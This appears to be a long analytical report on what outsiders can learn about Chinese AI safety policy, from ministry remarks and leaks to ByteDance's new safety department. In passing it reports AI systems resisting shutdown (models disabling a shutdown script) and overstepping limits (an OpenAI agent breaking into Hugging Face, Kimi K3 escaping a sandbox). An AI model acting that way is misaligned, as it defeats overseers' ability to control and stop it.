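A New York Times article by Lily Kuo, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), offers a simpler explanation. Kuo writes that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could respond by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. A government with that much power over its networks might well be less afraid of losing control of an AI.

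This may describe how many officials feel. But TC260's framework, released two weeks earlier, describes models that had disabled a shutdown script to keep working, so its drafters at least did not assume that switching off an AI would always be easy.

The reprint's summary, labelled as AI-generated, adds that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature and not as a destructive force. Such a broad claim is very hard to test, and there are prominent exceptions. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, told the 2024 conference in Shanghai that humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing about AI.

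#### What are they disagreeing about?

The think-tank studies disagree little about the facts. Carnegie and SCSP both describe a small group of experts who worry about catastrophic risk inside a system that prioritizes growth and political stability over that risk. Translation explains a bit more of the disagreement, because "control" and *anquan* can each carry two meanings at once. Xi's line about loss of control comes straight after a call for precise and effective oversight, so he could have meant regulators losing control of the industry as well as operators losing control of a model.

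The studies disagree mostly about how much weight to give each factor. Carnegie emphasizes the direction of change and the experts who pushed for it, SCSP the present power of each ministry, and China Media Project the rules that companies already have to follow. SCSP and China Media Project are more useful for finding out what a Chinese developer must do this year, while the trend Carnegie describes is more useful for judging what Beijing might agree to in three years.

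Assumptions also affect which questions analysts ask. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has received money from defence contractors and technology companies, and lists these donors publicly. Its June 2026 report, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), covers what Chinese AI means for American security. Remler had previously led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology. The report came out before the speech, so it can't be a response to it. But an analyst who starts by asking how Chinese AI could endanger the United States will view a sincere Chinese safety effort differently from one who starts by asking where the two countries could cooperate.

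In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. New rules of that kind would strengthen Carnegie's reading if they mention weapons or resistance to shutdown, and that of SCSP and China Media Project if they add only more questions about political content.

### What did the foreign ministry call fear-mongering?

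On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a short reply, which the state news agency Xinhua reported several times.

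| Posted (Beijing time) | Language | Who had called for a slowdown | Mentions Amodei's argument about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:37 | Chinese | Altman and Musk | No |
| 16:43 | English | Amodei, Altman and Musk | No |
| 22:01 (copy on a military news site) | Chinese | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Yes |
| 22:33 | English | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Yes |

Guo's answer is nearly identical in all four versions, but what he seems to be criticizing changes. In Xinhua's first Chinese report and its *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he seems to be dismissing the call for a slowdown. The later Chinese version includes the reporter's question, which mentions Amodei's claim about China, and Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) also mentions the claim. In these two versions, Guo could just as well be objecting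 to the portrayal of China as a threat.

Guo's Chinese wording is ambiguous. Where the English has "fear-mongering", he spoke of "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", and the threat could be AI or China. Xinhua narrowed this to narratives about the AI threat in its Chinese headline. In his answer, Guo didn't mention a slowdown or say whether he thought AI was dangerous.

Foreign journalists had to choose how to interpret Beijing's remarks. Rao's headline at Semafor describes Beijing as rejecting American calls to slow down. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the same remarks as a response to proposed curbs on China. SCSP takes them as a dismissal of Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown.

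Other Chinese commentary suggests that much of the objection was to American terms. The state newspaper Global Times complained of fearmongering "over China" but quoted an expert who said that no winner of the race could escape the risks of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that American proposals for control would make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. Lim (2026) concludes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards.

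So the remark is poor evidence that Chinese officials think AI is safe. Chen Yixin had published his list of AI risks the day before, and TC260 released the third version of its framework the same day Guo spoke. The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry to explain its view further and say how it assessed the danger of AI-made biological weapons, according to Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

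Whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on better terms is a separate question, and an important one in American politics. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a common argument: America can slow down only if China does, China won't, and therefore America can't. He says he has often heard it from people who first admit that they are not China experts. Guo's remark is weak evidence that China won't slow down, because he was replying to an American company chief who also wanted to keep China behind, not to a mutual offer from the American government. Trump said before the September summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was. That is better evidence, though it is only Trump's account.

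### What can a visitor find out?

The most detailed recent fieldwork comes from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, an American research centre that had three contributors at the July 2026 conference. It is most useful for learning things that nobody in China would put in an official document. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese contacts most often asked for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also brought up, unprompted, an international standard for testing AI safety modelled on the nuclear inspection agency's. Developers mostly treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules and gave very little priority to loss of control (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

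Conferences can also give early warning. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. That September, a speaker at the United Nations showed a slide that included a network with nearly the same name as CnAISDA's Chinese name. CnAISDA officially launched five months later.

What visitors notice depends on which parts of an event they attend. Samm Sacks, writing in DigiChina's forum, found Moonshot's booth rather bare, though the company's new model was causing an uproar in Washington that week. In the smaller sessions, she heard people ask whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers and who should be liable for an AI agent's actions. The leaders spoke in a building across the street from the public exhibition.

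Two people at the same event can also come away with opposite impressions. Graylin and colleagues report that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". In the same publication, contacts close to the regulators say safety in practice means security and control of information. Both may well be right, because the researcher was judging the speech and the contacts were describing their work.

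#### Contacts with something to gain

Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American limits on chips make AI less safe, because companies short of computing power will cut corners on testing. These contacts would benefit if the limits went away. Their argument could still be partly true, but a shortage of chips can't easily explain why so few results are public, since Alibaba is much richer than DeepSeek and both got an F for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute.

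The heads of several AI laboratories also told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that officials were considering export controls on advanced models. Graylin offers three explanations: the companies had not heard yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than the reports implied. Another possibility is that the companies knew and kept quiet. The interviews revealed this conflict, but readers can't tell from the interviews alone which explanation is right.

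#### What anonymity costs

Nathan Labenz, who visited Tsinghua's new safety hub, promised his contacts anonymity. He would probably have heard much less in his two weeks in China that July without that promise. Only a visit can turn up details like his story about the company whose AI agent follows American safety discussions. But because he didn't name the company, other journalists can't ask it to confirm or deny the story.

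Anonymity also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Labenz and Graylin were both at events in Shanghai that month. If each reports a view from an unnamed developer, a reader can't tell whether two developers hold it or one developer spoke to both visitors. Even interviews with different people may add less than they seem to if those people all work in the same circle. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry about as much information as 1.8 independent answers.

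Researchers can reduce the problem without exposing anyone by stating how many people they interviewed, what kind of job each had, and whether the person saw an event or only heard about it. Singer and colleagues give the number only as "dozens", and in the main text they seldom tie a claim to a particular interview. Their account of rival Chinese groups bidding to become the national institute in late 2024 is plausible, but a reader can check only parts of it, such as the websites that some of the groups put up.

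### Who gets into the room?

Track 2 dialogues have the same strengths and weaknesses, but to a greater degree. They can show what well-connected Chinese experts will say to foreigners, and sometimes what they will sign. Yao is one of the main organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose statements warn of existential risks from AI, and by mid-2025 Xue Lan had signed two of the three. Signing in public carries some personal risk for a Chinese academic, so a signature deserves more weight than a friendly remark in private, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

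Contact with foreigners can also change what observers are trying to measure, as it did when foreign advice helped to bring CnAISDA into being.

Visits and dialogues draw on a narrow group of Chinese participants. Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, a Beijing scientist who has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI, appear repeatedly in foreign accounts of Chinese AI safety. They speak English well and know how to talk to foreigners. About 80% of the students in the master's programme Xue heads come from outside China. Fu's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, has for years joined dialogues with American think tanks. It writes that both governments increasingly see AI safety as a strategic issue, but that mistrust has also grown. That view may be correct, but people who run dialogues are likely to see a case for more of them.

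Visitors are much less likely to meet an official at the Ministry of State Security or an engineer at a provincial AI company. They therefore hear too much from people in China who worry about frontier risk, and probably too little from those who consider it a distraction or care mainly about political control. This could partly explain why analysts who rely on interviews disagree with those who rely on regulations.

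Silence among the wider public is also hard to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of control, not consent. Visitors who meet no critics can't conclude that none exist.

Travel has become harder for some of the people observers could learn most from. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly from fear that they would give away secrets. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of AI, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist, which may discourage cautious American institutions from working with it.

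Foreign researchers who go to China face legal risks. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security but does not define them closely. Earlier that year, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and detained five Chinese employees. A foreigner who asks about a published safety framework is probably in little danger. Asking an engineer for the unpublished results of a weapons test would be riskier, especially for the engineer if they answered.

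## What is known about deliberations inside ministries and laboratories?

Visitors to China can ask people what they think about AI risk, but can't read what those people write to one another at work. No ministry is known to have published the minutes of a meeting on frontier AI risk, and no Chinese developer is known to have published an internal assessment that made it change or delay a model. Disputes between agencies are almost as well hidden. Outsiders rely on leaks, anonymous remarks and evidence from organisations' hiring and spending.

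The public record is incomplete even for the most open parts of Chinese policymaking. The CAC usually publishes draft rules and invites comments, but it doesn't normally publish the comments it gets, whereas American agencies usually post theirs online. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text asked companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz attributes the change to companies telling officials that they couldn't promise accuracy. That is plausible, but nobody abroad can look up which companies objected or what else they asked for.

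Observers may soon be able to run the same check on a draft cybercrime law from January 2026, which Labenz also describes. The draft would make AI companies watch for and report the mass production of malicious code. If the final law omits that clause, somebody probably argued against it.

Advice to the top leaders is even harder to find out about. The Politburo, the two dozen or so people who lead the Party, sometimes invites an expert to lecture them. The official summary of its April 2025 session on AI named the lecturer, a professor from Xi'an, and gave Xi's remarks at length. It left out the professor's recommendations and the members' replies.

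### When someone in the room talks

In July 2026 Reuters described private meetings at which officials and AI companies discussed restricting foreign access to China's best models. The full report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), is useful partly because it states how many anonymous sources gave each detail.

| Detail | Sources |
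|---|---|
| The meetings took place, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies | 3 |
| Participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models | 2 |
| The limits might apply only to future models | 2 |
| Officials feared that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos model against China | 2 |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology might become a national security offence | 1 |
| New measures might restrict who can fund AI start-ups | 1 |

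The last two rows come from the same person, so presenting them as government plans would overstate the evidence. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended. The ministry, the commission and the three companies did not reply to Reuters. The report doesn't mention the CAC, the agency that foreign observers of AI safety watch most closely. The CAC may have attended, but an observer who followed only its publications would have missed the discussion.

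By this account, the officials wanted to keep valuable technology in China and were worried about American hacking. If Beijing later stops companies from releasing their strongest models openly, the decision would therefore be weak evidence that officials feared losing control of the models, though foreigners may well describe it as a response to frontier AI risk. It would reduce some of that risk whatever the reason for it.

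### Advice that only officials read

Much Chinese policy advice is written in *neican* (内参, "internal reference"), which are restricted reports for officials. State news agencies have compiled them for decades, and universities and think tanks also write them. An official's rank affects which ones they can see. Authors hope above all for a *pishi*, a written comment from a leader, because it can get a ministry to start work on their proposal. Many universities count a *pishi* as an achievement when they assess their staff.

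This gives academics a strong reason to put effort into reports that foreigners never see. A published article may be a later, tidier version of the same advice, and so a good guide to it, or it may leave out the most useful parts, such as criticism of a particular ministry. Private reports can also mislead, since someone competing for a busy leader's attention may exaggerate a danger or recommend what the leader already wants to do.

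A professor might sign an international statement about AI escaping human control, then write a *neican* asking for more computing power for Chinese laboratories, and be sincere in both. A foreigner who knew only the statement would think the professor favoured caution, while an official who knew only the *neican* might think the professor was keen on faster development. No *neican* on frontier AI risk appears to have become public, so nobody abroad can say how often private advice differs from public statements, or usually in which direction.

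Experts occasionally publish advice that resembles what officials are discussing. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarized a May 2026 roundtable of legal experts on open-source AI. They proposed a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. Within weeks, the commerce ministry was talking to companies about limits on advanced models. The experts may have influenced the ministry, or officials may have encouraged them to test an idea the officials already had. It could also be a coincidence, since American export controls had drawn wide attention to the subject that summer. Still, readers of the journal would have been better prepared than most people for the Reuters story about the ministry's talks.

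### What have the leaks contained?

Four large leaks from China between 2024 and 2025 are often cited as evidence of how the state uses technology in private.

- i-Soon (February 2024). Someone put files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor founded in Shanghai, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China’s commercial hacking industry* lists contracts with public agencies, a collection of targets and years of chats between employees. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found screenshots, sales documents and what were probably victims' data.
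- A dataset for censorship (March 2025). TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive content automatically. They included a complaint about rural poverty and an appeal for help against police who were extorting money from entrepreneurs. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the data came to 300 gigabytes and covered 38 categories, but its exact origin was unknown.
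- GoLaxy (August 2025). Researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States published an account of documents from this Beijing company. The documents describe AI tools for writing tailored propaganda and contain profiles of members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running networks of fake accounts.
- Knownsec (November 2025). Reports of a breach at this Chinese security company described more than 12,000 files, including hacking tools and lists of foreign targets. The files were apparently online only briefly, so fewer people have been able to check them.

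None of the four seems to mention loss of control or testing whether models can help with biological weapons. No leak with such material appears to have come out in 2026 either. The closest was an internal ByteDance email in October about a new safety department, and the company may have been happy for the press to have it.

#### How do analysts know that a leak is genuine?

The i-Soon files are the best example because so many people examined them. Analysts quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* pointed to the amount of material, the detailed chat logs and the overlap with technical traces of known attacks. Two employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the Chinese police were investigating the leak. *Attributing I-SOON*, by the hacker-tracking company Recorded Future, connected the material to three hacking groups that researchers had already named.

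Some of these checks are stronger than others. Volume and detail used to be decent evidence, because inventing years of office chat took a lot of work, but a language model can now produce it with little effort. A match with known attacks is better evidence, especially when the matching detail was never public, because a forger could have copied anything in a published report. Confirmation from the two employees is also strong evidence, because they had little to gain from backing up an embarrassing story.

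A genuine archive can still contain false statements. I-Soon was trying to sell its services, so it may have exaggerated. According to text that accompanied the files, the company had targeted NATO and the governments of India, Thailand, Vietnam and South Korea, a claim Unit 42 said it still had to verify. Someone could also slip a few forged pages into thousands of real ones. So a reader who wants to rely on a particular page needs evidence about that page.

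The main difficulty with the censorship dataset is identifying its owner. A security researcher found it on an unprotected server. Its contents make its purpose fairly clear, but without knowing who owned it, nobody can say whether a ministry ordered the system or whether anyone ever used it.

#### Why leaks give a lopsided picture

John Hultquist of the security company Mandiant called the i-Soon leak "narrow, but it is deep", according to Michigan Public (2024). The description fits the whole collection of leaked files. Most of them come from contractors, which have more outsiders handling their data than a ministry does, and perhaps more disgruntled employees. The state hires contractors for hacking, propaganda and monitoring, and has much less reason to share its internal discussions of frontier AI risk with them.

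Suppose an agency held ten meetings about censorship and ten about loss of control, and invited contractors only to the ones about censorship. A leak from a contractor would make the agency seem to care only about censorship. Outsiders tend to treat leaks as the truth behind official statements, so they may conclude that the public language about safety is insincere. They may be right, but these leaks can't settle the question, because they come from places where nobody would expect to find a discussion of frontier safety.

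There may also be fewer documents of that kind to leak. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in public whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). If most executives think like Xu, few will have asked for a study of loss of control. They don't all think like him, though. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

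### Traces that organisations leave

Researchers who can't see internal documents can look at what institutions buy, whom they hire and what they tell investors. One advantage of this evidence over speeches is that most of it takes money or effort to produce.

#### Tenders

Chinese public bodies publish many of their invitations to bid for contracts. ASPI's *The Party’s AI* (2025) combines procurement documents with company filings, job advertisements and tests of models. It finds that the authorities are using large language models to automate censorship, strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads.

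Tenders cover only what agencies buy from outside. If CAICT's own staff build a test for deception, there may be no tender, whereas a city police force that wants surveillance software has to find a supplier. Someone who studied only tenders would therefore see much more surveillance than safety testing, whatever the true proportions. An agency can also cancel a purchase, or buy a system and hardly use it.

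#### ByteDance's new department

The most informative recent evidence of internal deliberations is a reorganisation at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 13 October 2026 the Shanghai news outlet The Paper reported on an internal email about a new department at Seed, ByteDance's AI laboratory. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Yan Lin will lead the department and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The department's work includes rules for model behaviour, safety evaluations, alignment training and monitoring. It is also meant to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced models.

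The last item matters most because Chinese developers have published almost nothing about whether their models could help with such weapons, and it shows one of the largest assigning the question to a named person. This is much stronger evidence than a vaguer announcement about "responsible AI" would have been.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* repeats The Paper's claim that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department. The department is absorbing the existing Responsible AI team and part of the team that works on chat, so many of its staff aren't new. 郑, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, points out that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand more tests or hold back a feature. Outside observers can't infer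 these powers from the department's name and list of duties.

ByteDance's motive is also uncertain. It may be preparing for regulation, since the duties overlap with the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May. It also sells agents to businesses, which will want to know that an agent won't exceed its permissions. 郑 doubts that regulation alone explains the change.

Two months earlier, ByteDance had reportedly created its "data and safety" department, which turned out to work mostly on training data. TechNode reported that the department grew out of a 2023 data team and is led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. It operates alongside Seed, while the October department is inside Seed. English readers who count headlines will therefore also make the mistake of finding two new safety departments at ByteDance in 2026, when only the second is clearly about model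 safety.

#### Job advertisements

The day after the email became public, Seed announced that it was looking for ten researchers for the new department. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) gives the locations as Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The recruits are to work on safety rules and evaluations, on training methods that include automated attacks by one model on another, and on ways to detect, block and trace unforeseen risks. Seed promised resources to match those for its frontier model research.

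If CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of safety staffing at Chinese companies is roughly right, ten recruits would at least double ByteDance's safety staff. But ten is Seed's hiring target, which doesn't show how large the department is or how many people will accept. Some of the recruits may work in California, so a count of safety researchers in China may need to exclude them. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the company promised a long-term investment in safety. An observer could test that promise in a year by looking for the recruits' names on papers and model reports.

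#### Prospectuses

A publicly traded company has to describe its business and the main risks to investors, and its directors can be liable for false statements. Zhipu (now Z.ai) listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 (The Star, *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026), and MiniMax listed a day later. Two of the younger developers now have to report regularly to shareholders on matters that a private company can keep confidential, such as spending and legal disputes.

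The risk section of a prospectus is poor evidence of how much executives worry about harmful AI. A company may mention it only because lawyers list every danger they can think of, since a shareholder who loses money can't easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. Executives who do worry about it may still leave it out, because the section covers threats to the value of the shares. If a model helped someone poison a reservoir, the harm to the public would be far larger than any loss in the company's accounts.

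#### Staff

Employees know details that don't appear in filings. Official sources describe the government's testing process only in general terms, but an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that passing the tests had taken months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

The Hangzhou employee's account is also one person's experience of a system that was then about a year old. Labenz's contacts told him in 2026 that reviews now rarely cause long delays, so it would be a mistake to treat the employee's account as current.

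Foreigners may also find it harder to meet the employees who know the most. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The specialists who still attend foreign conferences will tend to be those whom officials trust or who don't work on anything sensitive.

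### What passes between companies and the regulator?

If Chinese companies discuss dangerous capabilities with any outsider, the CAC is an obvious candidate. Three claims about the companies' relationship with the CAC circulate abroad, and the strength of the evidence for them varies considerably.

The best-supported claim is that a new public service is reviewed twice, first by the provincial office and then by the CAC. Labenz heard that the company gives the provincial office access to its product, often through an API key that lets officials send questions to the model. The two-stage account fits the published filing lists, which record a province for every service. The Financial Times report of July 2024, whose text appears in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, also supports it. Several people involved told the paper that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba,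 Moonshot and 01.AI take part in a review.

Another claim is that the government held back the first Chinese chatbots for about six months in 2023 while it worked out its rules. Labenz presents this as his understanding from conversations, but public dates support it. Baidu showed Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and at first let in only invited users. The generative AI rules took effect on 15 August. On 31 August, five and a half months after showing Ernie Bot, Baidu opened it to everyone, and several competitors opened their chatbots the same day. Some of the products may have needed more work anyway, but rivals are unlikely to have all finished on the same day by chance.

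The 2023 delay is one of the few solid cases in which Beijing made its own AI companies wait, so it is often cited in arguments about whether China would ever slow down. It should be cited with some caution, because the models of 2023 were weak, officials worried largely about political content, and the wait ended once they had a procedure. The case shows that the government can delay a launch and will accept some commercial cost, but not whether it would do so over a biological risk while American companies were pulling ahead.

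The claim that companies and regulators are in touch every week, or even every day, has the weakest support. Labenz heard it from people at companies, whom he can't name. His impression was that they regarded the regulators as legitimate, though he wonders whether they would have told him otherwise. Frequent contact is quite believable, since a company with hundreds of millions of users has many things to clear with its regulator. But nobody has published a record of these conversations, which could be about a cyber evaluation or a list of banned phrases before a political anniversary.

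The little that is known about the content points mostly to the second kind. In the review that the Financial Times described, officials asked the models politically sensitive questions, including some about Xi, but they also looked at training data and safety procedures.

Officials publicise some of their contact with companies. In May 2026, as part of a national campaign against the misuse of AI, Shanghai's internet regulator called in 17 platforms, including AI services, app stores and open-source communities, and told them to review themselves and improve their technical safeguards. MLex's *Shanghai tightens oversight of AI platforms in national crackdown* (2026) summarises the official statement. Regulators have good reason to publicise a campaign like this, but less reason to announce that a company came to them with a frightening test result.

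Labenz also couldn't find out how the CAC decides whether a new version of a model needs another full review. Some versions get their own entry in the registry and others don't. This decision may be the most important one in the process for frontier AI risk, because a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in an upgrade to an approved service.

### Are American laboratories any more open?

More is known about deliberations inside American laboratories than Chinese ones, though much of the difference comes from people and institutions that the companies don't control. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of private emails between its founders into the public record. Former employees have criticised American laboratories in open letters and under their own names. Thorbecke mentions a researcher who left Anthropic and warned that AI developers seriously believe the technology could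 "kill us all" within a decade. She also notes that Anthropic raised existential dangers in its own prospectus. American developers publish system cards with many new models, which are long reports on the tests they ran and the faults they found.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, setting off a public argument about what OpenAI should have done. Less is known about an incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3. The American firm Frontier Security reported that the model had exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Outsiders know this only because a foreign company was running the test, and they don't know how Moonshot's staff reacted or whether the staff told the CAC.

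Chinese censorship could hide a more serious incident. Labenz's contacts gave him the example of a small plane that had hit a building in Beijing. They said the event had disappeared from the Chinese internet, but they knew about it from foreign media. Foreign journalists would have more trouble discovering that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese company's servers, because the break-in would leave no visible damage.

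Much is also hidden in the United States. Until reporters exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Developers choose what to include in their system cards. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company called in law enforcement before it learned whose agent it was.

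## Which way do the gaps bias the picture, and how can a claim be checked?

The missing evidence biases the picture in different directions. From abroad, talk about frontier AI risk probably looks more influential in China than it is, while the routine work companies do to satisfy the regulator looks smaller than it is. Many people abroad most want to know whether Chinese developers test their models for help with weapons or for loss of control, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether outside observers overestimate or underestimate this testing.

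### What makes the work look larger?

People who track AI safety in China look for writing on the subject and report what they find. In May 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China covered an essay on AI-enabled cyberattacks by Wang Ying, an official at the state secrets bureau of the city of Xi'an. The newsletter's writers thought it was one of the clearest public statements by a Chinese official on how AI makes such attacks easier, but added that a local official's views are only a limited signal. The newsletter leaves out local officials who wrote about other subjects that month, so its readers can't tell how common Wang's concern is. To find out, someone would have to take 100 essays by such officials at random and count how many raise it.

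Trackers can also interpret a vaguely reported event as safety-related. China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI that same month. The Chinese summary had few details, and Britain had not yet published one. The newsletter suggested that frontier safety might have been on the agenda, because the British government cares about it. It marked this as unconfirmed, but people who repeat the story can easily leave that out.

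Messages written for foreigners are a larger problem. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* fear that Beijing will use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. They can point to the 2024 US-China talks in Geneva, where foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation and the two sides achieved little. The article counters that China has paid more attention to AI risks as the models have improved, and that the two countries have reached limited agreements before.

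Comparing what Chinese officials say to foreigners with what they put into domestic rules is more useful than guessing at motives, which can't settle that argument. AI Safety in China noted that the long-term risks TC260 dropped from its draft standard in 2024 were still missing from the final version in April 2025. Meanwhile, the committee's non-binding framework discussed those risks at more length each year. An observer who counts mentions of frontier AI risk will therefore mostly be counting non-binding documents. Concordia's paper count has a similar bias because it includes papers whether or not any developer uses them.

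### What makes it look smaller?

The best evidence of hidden work comes from the same standards. AI Safety in China reports that companies have to hand over keyword lists and test sets when they register a service. One standard calls for at least 200 fine-tuning examples for each of 31 risks, or at least 6,200 for a company that follows it. Hardly any of this material becomes public, so outsiders who look only at publications will almost certainly underestimate this kind of work. But most of it concerns content, so it adds little to the case that companies manage frontier AI risk. Companies are silent about frontier tests, and they may be doing a lot of testing or none.

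Local rules are another omission. In October 2026 the official magazine Outlook, in an article that Sina reposted, described local AI legislation as exploratory work for future national rules on AI safety. An English-language reader who waits for a national law may miss the rules that cities and provinces are already trying out.

Secrecy can hide activity for months. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had privately discussed export limits with AI companies, but the commerce ministry did not publish its draft controls until 16 October. Without that report, an observer would have recorded nothing about these discussions over the summer.

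News about China also tends to reach foreigners as news about rivalry. One reason the ministry gave for its draft was the misuse of AI, including systems that write and alter malicious software by themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that reason well below the headline. The headline isn't wrong, because rivalry was part of the story, and one headline can't establish a general habit. But people who read only headlines will remember a measure partly meant to improve safety as a move in a trade war.

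### How many events do the trackers miss?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, works for lists of events. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose tracker A lists 40 Chinese AI safety events in a month, tracker B lists 30, and 20 events are on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is

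40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

B's list can be used to test A's coverage. A found 20 of B's 30 events, or two-thirds. If A also found two-thirds of all other events, its 40 events are two-thirds of a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50 different events (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten events are on neither list.

The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find an event if A has found it. That is rarely true in a small field where people read one another's newsletters, and copying makes the overlap too large, which makes the estimated total too small. Suppose B took eight of the 20 shared events from A's newsletter and would otherwise have missed them. B would then have found 22 events independently, 12 of them also on A's list, and the estimate would rise to 40 × 22 / 12, or about 73.

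The same problem arises, even if the trackers never read each other, when some events are much easier to find than others. Suppose 15 of the shared events were speeches and national rules that both trackers were certain to find. Among the remaining, more obscure events, A found 25 and B found 15, with five in common. That gives an estimate of 25 × 15 / 5 = 75 obscure events and 90 events in total, 50% more than the first estimate.

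The estimate can also be too high. This happens if A covers mainly law and B mainly technical papers, because the overlap will be small for that reason alone. It also happens if the trackers list one meeting under two different English names and nobody notices.

None of these corrections accounts for events that no public source records. If ministries held 100 secret meetings about loss of control that month, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 60, because it covers only events that a tracker could have found.

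### What became of the AI Law?

Another way to look for bias is to check old expectations that events have since tested. The planned national AI Law is the best case, with a record going back to 2023.

| Date | Body | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council | Prepare a draft AI Law for the legislature |
| May 2025 | State Council | Advance legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI |
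| May 2026 | State Council | Speed up comprehensive legislation for that purpose |
| May 2026 | National legislature | Have the bodies concerned research and draft it, and review it if circumstances allow |
| November 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation |

AI Safety in China records the earlier wording. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, covers the two plans of May 2026. The last row comes from Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which also reports that China still had no national law specifically on AI. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the government has not published an official draft either.

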